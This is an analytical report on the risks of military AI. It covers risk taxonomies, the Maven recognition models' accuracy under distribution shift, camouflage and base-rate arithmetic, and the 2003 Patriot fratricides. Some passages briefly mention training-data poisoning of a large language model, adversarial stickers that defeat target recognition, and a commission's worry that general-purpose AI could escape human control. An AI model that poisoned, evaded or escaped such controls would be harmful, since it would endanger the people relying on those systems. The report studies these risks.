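# Risks from AI in Military Systems: Uncertainty in Single Systems, in Their Interaction, and in New Systems

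## Kinds of risk and the three levels of uncertainty

Military AI is software that armed forces use to recognise objects, predict events, recommend actions or carry them out. Some of it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data and applies them to new cases. The simpler forms have a long history, but newer systems take on less clearly defined tasks in less predictable settings, and their failures can kill the wrong people or widen a war. Researchers can list the ways this might happen fairly easily. Estimating how often it will happen over years of use is much harder, because little is known about how these systems behave alone, how they interact, and how future systems will behave.

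Military software now ranges from narrow recognition tools to weapons that act alone. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system from pictures it had collected from the internet and offered it to Ukraine. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), who survey military systems in *Stop Saying "AI"*, think its likely uses there include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. They also describe Lavender, a decision-support system of the Israel Defense Forces. Such systems, which date from the 1970s, gather and rank information or propose actions, while a person formally decides. Lavender uses phone and messaging records, social media links and frequent changes of address to give each person in a database a risk score, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews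 with Israeli intelligence analysts.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a munition that detects and destroys enemy radars by itself, has been in service for years. *Responsible by Design* (2025) includes it among current uses. The report is by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023. According to the report, more than 40 states have also deployed autonomous ship-mounted guns against missiles and aircraft since the 1980s.

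### Five categories, and what other lists add

In *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article for the Defence Horizon Journal, Clemens Kerschbaum and Raphael Dachs reviewed recent literature on military AI and found five recurring kinds of risk.

- Distorted decisions and unintended escalation. Software misreads its data and identifies a threat that is not there, and a military response follows before anyone has checked. Faked video or a false alarm can have the same effect when a person still holds the trigger. Kerschbaum and Dachs see the danger as greatest where data are scarce or poor, as in nuclear early warning.
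- Ethical and legal problems. Leaving lethal force to machines may break the laws of war, biased software may put more civilians in danger, and it becomes harder to hold anyone to account. States that keep to the rules may also fall behind states that don't.
- Security weaknesses. An opponent can hack a system, plant false examples in its training data, or alter what its sensors see. The US Army Research Laboratory showed that stickers on a vehicle can stop recognition software from identifying it as a military target.
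- An arms race. States compete for a technology in which they expect the winner to take nearly everything.
- Over-reliance. Staff stop questioning the output and gradually lose the skill to do the job themselves, much as drivers with GPS have forgotten how to navigate. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias: people accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

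These five risks differ in kind. A wrong identification is an event that someone could in principle count. Over-reliance is a reason such events go uncorrected, and an arms race is a condition under which they probably become more common. Adding up five probabilities would therefore count some harms twice, and some of the probabilities would have no clear meaning.

In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) separates causes from consequences more sharply. One cluster of risks covers failures of the technology, in safety, cybersecurity and human-machine interaction. The other covers effects on global security, namely miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. She then describes how the first can lead to the second, as when a system that handles unfamiliar input badly malfunctions, causing a government to miscalculate and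 a conflict to escalate.

Kerschbaum and Dachs do not include proliferation, including help with weapons of mass destruction, in their five categories. They also leave out under-reliance, the mistake of ignoring a system that is right, which Puscas lists alongside over-reliance. Puscas has no separate heading for law and ethics, and she treats competition between states as a factor that multiplies other risks. Her purpose explains much of the difference. She was laying the groundwork for confidence-building measures, which states use to reduce mistrust, so she asked what might start or worsen a conflict between them.

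Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim have a narrower subject. Their policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, deals only with how AI failures could make a crisis worse, and it separates three routes:

- Accidental escalation: an operation that uses AI, or that interferes with an opponent's AI, sets off failures nobody foresaw.
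- Inadvertent escalation: an insecure, badly trained or misapplied system feeds leaders bad information, and they act on it.
- Deliberate escalation: leaders discover that someone has compromised one of their systems, no longer know which of their forces they can count on, and choose to strike while they still can.

The phrase "unintended escalation" covers accidental and inadvertent escalation but not deliberate escalation. Deliberate escalation can occur because the software's owners stop trusting it during a crisis, even if it has not malfunctioned, so a count of software failures would miss such cases.

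The GC REAIM commissioners cover the widest range of risks. They sort risks by setting (international peace and security, armed conflict, and uses outside armed conflict such as policing) and include several that the shorter lists omit, among them dependence on foreign suppliers and private firms, threats to human rights outside war, and the possibility that a future general-purpose AI escapes human control. They also list possible benefits, such as giving leaders earlier warning of an attack, and so more time to think, or helping inspectors verify an arms treaty. They found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces harm to civilians, which is probably the benefit armed forces would most like to claim.

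An account of risk should include a system's benefits, because a decision about using the system depends on how the risk of using it compares with the risk of not using it. Without the system, tired people keeping watch with binoculars also make mistakes.

All these lists overlap considerably. Even *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), which covers only AI-powered lethal autonomous weapons, has escalation, unreliability in unfamiliar environments and the erosion of human oversight as its leading concerns. But agreement about what could go wrong is not evidence of how likely it is. GC REAIM comes closest to a ranking. It grades each military activity as low, moderate or high, and puts command and control, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations at the top. Those grades came from the commission's meetings and drafting, not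 from a count of failures.

### Risk, uncertainty and the three levels

Puscas quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A car insurer deals with risk in this sense because it has records of millions of drivers and can estimate closely how many will crash next year, though not which ones. Uncertainty, in the strict sense, means lacking the knowledge to give such a probability, or even to list the possible outcomes.

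Some definitions do not separate risk from uncertainty. The International Organization for Standardization defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and Kerschbaum and Dachs likewise treat uncertainty as a component of risk. The distinction is still useful when asking whether something can be quantified, because a figure for something uncertain can look exactly like a figure for something measured.

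The most uncertain risks are what Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, called "unknown unknowns". These are possible failures that nobody has thought of, so nobody has assigned them a probability. Kerschbaum and Dachs recommend red teaming, in which people play the enemy and attack a system to find its hidden weaknesses. Red teaming turns some unknown unknowns into known problems, but it can't show how many are left.

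Kerschbaum and Dachs place uncertainty at three levels: one specific system, the interaction of several systems, and the development of entirely new ones.

A smoke alarm is an everyday example of uncertainty about a single system. It can pass every laboratory test and then go off whenever someone makes toast in a small kitchen. The owner knows what the alarm is for and roughly how it works, but could not have predicted how often it would give false alarms there.

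Navigation apps show how systems that each work correctly can cause problems together. Each app correctly sends its driver down a quiet side street to avoid a jam, but when thousands of drivers follow, the side street jams too. Testing one app on one phone would never reveal this. In military use, the interacting parts may belong to one force, as in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. They may also come from different manufacturers, or belong to opposing sides that share no information and have strong reasons to mislead each other.

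New systems can pose risks that past records don't cover. A road-safety office in 1990 with perfect accident records could not have used them to estimate the risk from drivers typing messages on their phones. Chatbots in military intelligence, which feature in a 2026 case involving a Chinese cargo ship, are recent enough to pose the same difficulty.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a similar range, from one user's query of a single system to the direction of the whole field several years ahead. Unknown unknowns can occur anywhere in this range, but there are probably fewest for a single system that has been in service for a long time and most for systems that do not exist yet.

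The GC REAIM commissioners are wary of that last group, and insist that nobody should call something a risk or an opportunity because of what AI systems could potentially do. This is a sensible guard against sales talk and alarmism, but applied strictly it would leave nothing to say about new systems, because a machine that nobody has built has no track record. The commissioners themselves make an exception when they discuss AI that surpasses human control, though they call such scenarios speculative. A better rule might be to allow discussion of such scenarios without numerical estimates of the risk.

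### The predictability problem

Much of the uncertainty about a single system is about what it will do. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, call the difficulty of predicting this the "predictability problem", and apply the term to correct as well as incorrect outcomes.

Predictability and accuracy are different properties. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is inaccurate but predictable, so its owner can subtract two. A recognition system that is right 99 times in 100 is accurate, but if nobody can tell which cases it will get wrong, nobody knows when to double-check it.

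Correct behaviour can also cause problems. The German firm Helsing had its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in a mock air battle against a piloted one, with a person on board to supervise. Software of this type learns by trial and error in simulation, and Wood and colleagues note that this can produce strategies no human would have considered. Such a manoeuvre might win the fight but endanger a pilot flying alongside who did not expect it. An opponent might also mistake it for a deliberate signal.

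*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that originality is one of the reasons people use AI, and demanding full predictability would limit it. Hoffman and Kim describe a related dilemma for commanders. They want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but relying on it creates a new uncertainty about when the AI will fail and what will follow.

### What a long-term estimate needs

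A numerical estimate of long-term risk needs a defined harm, the number of occasions on which it could occur, a failure rate per occasion, and reason to think the rate will hold.

If *p* is the failure rate and *N* the number of occasions, the expected number of failures is *N* × *p*. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose a system makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 uses on average. A trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no fatal mistake. Over 10,000 uses in the field, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

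After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials are thus compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 30 fatal mistakes in 10,000 uses, but also with a rate of zero. A clean test record is therefore rather weak evidence about rare and grave failures, even when the test conditions were perfect.

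Each of the four requirements is hard to meet for military systems. Harm must be defined so that people can recognise a case of it, as they can with "a strike on a building that the system wrongly identified as military". "Erosion of human judgement" is not usable until someone specifies what counts as a case. The count of occasions is often secret. Wood and colleagues had to make educated guesses about some systems because so much about them is classified.

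Failure rates are also hard to estimate when evidence of the failures is lost. Wood and colleagues give the example of software that predicts when aircraft need maintenance. The worst failures tend to destroy the aircraft along with its data, so the software learns mostly from aircraft that came back. Published figures can also measure something other than the failure rate. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained its targeting software on more than 800,000 images, but that number doesn't show how often the software fails. Wood and colleagues calculated that the images, played as film, would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours. The comparison is a little unfair because, as they accept, the engineers probably chose the images with care.

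The requirement that the failure rate will stay the same looks like the weakest point. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions of use and those of training and testing, and in war an intelligent opponent tries to create that difference. For example, stickers on a tank raise the failure rate of software used to recognize it. The rate therefore depends on both the system and its opponent, so tests on a range can't fully establish it. Some systems also keep learning in service, so a rate measured last year describes an earlier version of the system.

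Interaction between systems makes risk harder to estimate, because the formula assumes independent failures and copies of the same software tend to fail together. For new systems, there is no count of occasions, and it is unclear which older technology to use as a substitute. Kerschbaum and Dachs conclude that the complexity of the situation "significantly impedes" precise long-term estimates. That wording seems about right, since a rough estimate may be feasible for a well-defined harm from a system with a long service record.

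### One figure for many machines

Even with good data, it would still be unclear what "military AI" refers to. Wood and colleagues object to the term, arguing that it covers so many different systems that criticisms of one kind of system will not always apply to another. They would like to remove "AI" from these debates as far as possible.

Their examples are persuasive. Facial recognition raises worries about ethnic bias in how software judges appearance. Primer's software, which transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian radio, does not judge appearance, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Systems that nominate targets tempt people to let software decide who may be killed. With a missile that picks its final target within limits an operator has already set, the concerns are mostly about reliability. GAMECHANGER, which searches the US Department of Defense's internal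 rules, raises few concerns of any kind.

A single failure rate for all of these would be an average dominated by the most common use. If clerks run a million document searches for every hundred strikes that a targeting system recommends, the failure rate of "military AI" is effectively the failure rate of the search tool. That rate could fall every year even if the targeting system failed more often.

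The objection is weaker when different systems share parts. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items of training data were enough to compromise a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and underlies chatbots. If a tool that summarizes intelligence and a planning tool run on the same compromised model, a criticism of one applies directly to the other. Both are exposed to common-cause failure, in which safeguards that look separate fail together because they depend on the same thing.

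For reasons of length, Wood and colleagues also paid less attention to the setting in which people use the systems. GC REAIM, by contrast, includes among its four criteria whether a fault in one activity can cascade into others. A useful estimate would specify the system, the use and the period. The sum of such estimates would still be too low, because it would omit every failure that arises only when the systems interact.

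## Single systems: image recognition outside its test conditions

Project Maven, a US military programme, includes one of the few recognition systems whose accuracy is partly public. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, because its drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. For a commercial comparison, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar's satellites.

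The name Maven refers to both the recognition models and a platform called Maven Smart System. The models find vehicles, people and other objects in images. Palantir built the platform to show those detections alongside other intelligence, and US forces used it to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. A detection appears as a yellow box on the operator's screen and a person then has to check it, so Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The accuracy figures below are for the recognition models only.

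### From pixels to a confidence score

An image reaches the software as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network, the usual kind of recognition software, passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers to combinations of them, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. Engineers train the network on images that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for it to follow. The training procedure gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers to make wrong answers rarer.

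The last layer produces a raw score of any size for each possible label. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes the common next step, a formula called softmax. If the raw scores for a picture are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tank", softmax first raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. It then divides each of these by their sum, 64.7. This gives confidence scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the software reports "launcher, 84 per cent".

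Like probabilities, these scores each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 (apart from rounding), but the calculation doesn't compare them with how often the network has been right. A second network whose raw scores were always exactly double (8, 4 and 2 for this picture) would always pick the same label and be just as accurate, yet its confidence in "launcher" would be 98 per cent. The scores also have to add up to 1 when the picture shows something that isn't on the list. For a picture of a combine harvester, this network would still divide 100 per cent among launcher, truck and tank.

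Software that searches a whole scene must locate objects as well as name them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of such detectors, describes their output as a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Engineers usually set a threshold and discard boxes that score below it. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more real targets but also produces more false alarms, so any accuracy figure depends partly on the threshold.

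Scores are "calibrated" if they match how often the labels are correct, so that labels with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Franck and colleagues tested the calibration of a network that sorted 10,000 small photographs into vehicles and animals, and found that its scores were much too close to 0 and 1. The correction formula they fitted to the results converts a score of 0.99 into a probability of about 0.66.

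Correcting the scores in this way is easy, but it works only while conditions stay similar. A US Air Force test from 2021 shows how far confidence can exceed accuracy when conditions change. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An operator who saw only the confidence score would have had no reason to double-check the program's results.

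### What is public about Maven's accuracy

The best-known figures for Maven are also old. Bloomberg published them in 2024 from Pentagon data, and Military Times repeated them in March 2026. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Military Times does not give the number of images, the types of object or how long the analysts had for each image.

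It is also unclear what "correctly" covers. The 60 per cent could be the share of tanks that the software finds, in which case it misses 40 in every 100, or the share of its alarms that are right, in which case 40 in every 100 are false. Missed tanks endanger the commander's own troops, while false alarms endanger whoever is in the wrongly identified vehicle. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review for Lawfare of a new history of the programme, Kraus (2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia. That older figure seems to measure false alarms, and the 60 per cent may not, so comparing the two does not show that the software improved.

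The history is by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed many of the people involved. She told The Wire China that Maven's staff struggled to measure accuracy at all, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. That is slightly at odds with the 84 per cent figure, which may come from a later or narrower test.

Manson also gives the fullest public account of how Maven performed outside the Middle East. Most of the early video came from drones over that region, and the models eventually became good enough in desert conditions. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy dropped to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine, the models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. Detection scores there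 fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, and rose again only after the team collected new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the models.

Newer accounts contain more description than measurement. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has run Maven's image-recognition work, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models have improved "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures or test conditions with the claim. CSIS considers the whole platform dramatically better than in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The programme began collecting images of Chinese vessels in 2023 and has since demonstrated a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer, but according to Manson, accuracy on ships is still lower than anyone would want. Today's models are probably better than the 2024 figures suggest, but how much better,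 and where, is not public.

### New terrain, weather and wreckage

Maven's trouble in the Philippines and Ukraine is a clear case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, illustrate it with overhead pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany. Software that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily find them in Russia or Germany, because the landscapes look so different. They add that operators can sometimes see performance getting worse, but not always.

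A network can fail in this way because training reinforces the use of any feature that helps separate the labels in the training images. If most tanks in those images stand on sand, a sandy background helps to predict "tank", and the network may depend on it. A person who learned to recognise tanks in the desert would also associate them with sand, but would know that a tank can be in a forest too.

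War produces several kinds of shift at once. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish changes in how images look (through weather, light or a different sensor) from changes in the surroundings and in how common each type of object is. They argue that these shifts affect detectors more than software that only labels whole images, because errors in one stage of a detector carry over to the next. If the stage that proposes object locations misses a vehicle in the snow, improving the labelling stage cannot recover it.

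Weather can affect image recognition in ways that would surprise a human observer. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle and covered a growing share of each picture with grey. With about 80 per cent of the picture covered, one model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy when the grey formed broad bars, but 60 points when it formed thin streaks like rain. Bars leave some parts of the vehicle intact, while streaks interrupt every part of it. Real rain looks different from the artificial rain in the test, so the figures indicate the kind of weakness but not its size in the field.

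More training on the right vehicles does not necessarily help in bad weather. When van Woerden and colleagues retrained only the final layer of one model on military vehicles, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. Its robustness score for snow, which is the average share of its clear-weather accuracy that it keeps as the snow thickens, fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives the average accuracy in snow, which was about 30 per cent before retraining and 32 per cent after it. Retraining therefore gave the model a large advantage in clear weather but almost none in snow, and a buyer who tested it only in clear weather would have expected it to do much better in snow than it did.

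Larger models coped better in the Dutch tests, but that does not seem to be true in general. In tests on *SULAND v2* (2026), a set of images for testing landmine detection from drones and ground robots, larger models were not consistently better. The ranking of the detectors also changed between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so the detector that wins a standard trial may not be the best one for the place where an army will fight.

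### An enemy who adapts

Unlike snow, camouflage is meant to defeat recognition. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, another TNO team (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles of 15 types, then tested it on seven of those types with and without ordinary camouflage. Mean average precision fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and combines naming the vehicle correctly with placing the box around it accurately, so it is not a percentage of right answers.

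The test set held only 303 images of camouflaged vehicles, most of them taken close up from the ground. The vehicles were generally still easy to see, and the hard part was telling similar types apart. Software using images from a drone at several thousand metres might not detect the vehicle at all. The drop in the field could therefore be larger, although the training set was also tiny by military standards.

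Researchers have also studied adversarial examples, which are patterns designed to mislead a neural network. The stickers from the US Army Research Laboratory project are adversarial examples. In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen (2022) ran an air attack twice in a commercial war game to see how such patterns might affect a whole operation. The attackers destroyed their target in about 6 minutes with normal recognition, but the mission lasted about 31 minutes when the target had altered camouflage.

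Kerschbaum and Dachs cite this result in *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* as a delay from 6 minutes to over 30. The outcome was worse than that for the attackers, who lost four aircraft and gave up. But the experiment is weak evidence about camouflage. Chen did not test any pattern on recognition software. The simulation assumed that the target had become harder to recognise, by a random amount, and there was only one run of each kind. The experiment shows how a recognition failure could spoil the rest of a mission, but not how often such a failure would happen.

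Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks of this kind meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They require a lot of knowledge about the opponent's software and are difficult to carry out in the real world, where cheaper and more conventional methods often work better. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further.

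Experience in Ukraine fits this view. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The main threat to recognition on a battlefield may well be nets and branches, which armies have used for a century and which are available to everyone.

Camouflage is only one way to attack image recognition. Kerschbaum and Dachs mention that radar and infrared imaging can be deceived in similar ways, and that attackers can tamper with the specialised chips that run the software. These chips often lack standard security protections. RAND's study covered radar images as well as ordinary ones, but it did not cover tampered chips or decoys, which are meant to cause false alarms rather than missed targets.

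### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. People tend to ignore this rarity, which is measured by the base rate, the share of all examined objects that are the kind being sought. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass under a drone in a week and 100 of them are missile launchers. The software detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. In new terrain, detection falls to 60 per cent and the false-positive rate rises to 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

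| | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms, from 9,900 other vehicles | 495 | 990 |
| All alarms | 585 | 1,050 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 6% |

A system with "90 per cent detection" is therefore wrong in about 85 of every 100 alarms, even under familiar conditions. False alarms outnumber correct ones because the system wrongly flags 5 per cent of a very large group and correctly flags 90 per cent of a very small one. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

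Test sets tend to hide this problem because they usually contain similar numbers of each type of object. The Dutch training images, for example, included exactly 24 of each vehicle. If launchers made up half of the 10,000 vehicles, the same software would give 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be right instead of 15 per cent. A confidence score that engineers calibrated on the balanced set would be far too high in the field, even with perfect weather and no camouflage.

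False alarms do not automatically become strikes, and the danger depends on how well people check the vehicles the software flags. The software can still be very useful. In familiar terrain it reduces 10,000 vehicles to 585 for a person to check, including 90 of the 100 launchers.

As a rough illustration, if reviewers judged 84 per cent of vehicles correctly, the published figure for human analysts, and were equally accurate on launchers and other vehicles, they would confirm about 76 of the 90 launchers and about 79 of the 495 false alarms. Roughly half of the vehicles on the final list would not be launchers. In new terrain, the list would hold about 50 launchers and 158 other vehicles. Real reviewers can do better if they take longer or consult other intelligence, and worse if the software has already influenced them or if the vehicles that confuse it tend to confuse people too. Kraus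 quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### People make mistakes too, and software can be retrained

Supporters of Maven reasonably reply that the alternative is to rely on people, who also make mistakes. Kraus reports that during one early raid, a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. A member of the Maven team who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011 told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human" and that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

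That last claim is too strong. In the 2024 figures, the machine was well below the analysts on average, and it is hard to imagine a trained person falling to 10 per cent when looking at snow, as the machine did in Ukraine. The more limited claim, that software sometimes notices what people miss, is well supported. So much video goes unwatched that the alternative to software is often nobody at all. A detector that finds 60 per cent of launchers is a poor substitute for a careful analyst, but it is better than no review.

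Supporters can also point out that retraining can improve a detector's poor results in new terrain. Stein and colleagues used image-generating AI to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs and retrained the detector. Its score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. This recovered slightly less than half of the original drop without using any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles for training. Retraining also helped in Ukraine.

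But retraining works only after someone has noticed the problem and obtained suitable images. Franck and colleagues propose a running chart that raises an alert when confidence scores stop matching results. The chart requires the true answer for each case, which in war often arrives late or never. Suitable images are also scarce, because Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians. Someone then has to label the images. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, some of whom became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Manson worries most about how long the software takes to adjust. If it needs weeks to adjust to a new country, it will be at its worst in the first days of a war, when commanders most want speed.

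The image generator produced convincing branches and nets but did badly with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering that few public photographs show. For that type, retraining on artificial images lowered the detector's score from 75.4 to 70.9. The score rose above 75.4 only after the team adjusted the generator with 14 pairs of images, each including a real example. Retraining therefore seems to work best against camouflage that somebody has already seen, and an opponent can change its camouflage again.

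A direct trial could settle much of the disagreement between supporters and critics. People alone, software alone, and people using the software would analyze the same images, with the same staff hours for both human groups. The images would come from the region and season of intended use, with targets as rare as they are in practice, and independent evidence would establish what each vehicle was. The results would list missed targets and false alarms separately for each kind of weather and terrain. A team playing the enemy could change its camouflage after seeing how the software performed.

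If 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, such a trial would need about 10,000 vehicles to include 100 launchers. If the software found 60 of them, its true detection rate could still plausibly be between 50 and 70 per cent. A sample of 100 launchers is therefore enough to distinguish a detection rate of 60 per cent from one of 84 per cent, but not 80 per cent from 84. Testing each additional type of terrain or weather would take about as many vehicles again, and retraining the software would mean repeating at least part of the trial.

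## Single systems: the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its computer compares each object on its radar with rules that engineers wrote to describe how various threats fly, whereas Maven's recognition models learn from examples. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Because British and American boards investigated the shootdowns, much more is public about how the computer classified the aircraft and what the crews knew than is public for most newer weapons.

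### A weapon that fires unless someone stops it

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, which makes it an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

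An engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly there, and in a nuclear war a wasted interceptor would have mattered little. The Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

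When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of the response. Hawley heard several reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about over-reliance on automation in air defence, but the Army later shortened crews' training and staffed the batteries with less experienced people.

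### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the British board of inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Such missiles home in on radar, so the crew believed they were the target. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The system checked for a friendly identification signal but got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

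The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado matched it. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had paid little attention to recognising false alarms.

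The missing signal should have come from the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment. A ground station sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery could send the encrypted signal, known as Mode 4, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground staff had found the equipment working before take-off. The crew had no reason to use the procedure for returning with broken IFF.

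The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler identification query that could have given it a second chance to identify the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the air traffic around it.

Several of these safeguards were vulnerable to common-cause failure. The software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and without a reply the crew also lost its best reason to doubt the software. One fault in the Tornado could therefore lead both the software and the people supervising it to mistake the aircraft for a missile. The missing communications equipment left the crew without information about the wider airspace and may also explain why it lacked the Mode 1 codes. Even those codes might not have helped, since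 a power failure could have stopped the Tornado from replying in any mode. Anyone who multiplied the safeguards' individual failure rates would have greatly underestimated the danger.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the software in automatic mode. The computer could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

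On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight and, with no ballistic missile to find, hit White's aircraft. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what it had engaged.

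The standby arrangement was meant to prevent another mistaken launch, but it played a part in the next one. It added a human decision without ensuring that the person making it knew the effect of that decision.

Other accounts of the accident differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to investigators, two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated launch procedures. The public summary of that investigation did not explain the misidentification. Better rules for telling aircraft from missiles might have saved White if the software misread a real aircraft, but they might not have helped if interference created a false target.

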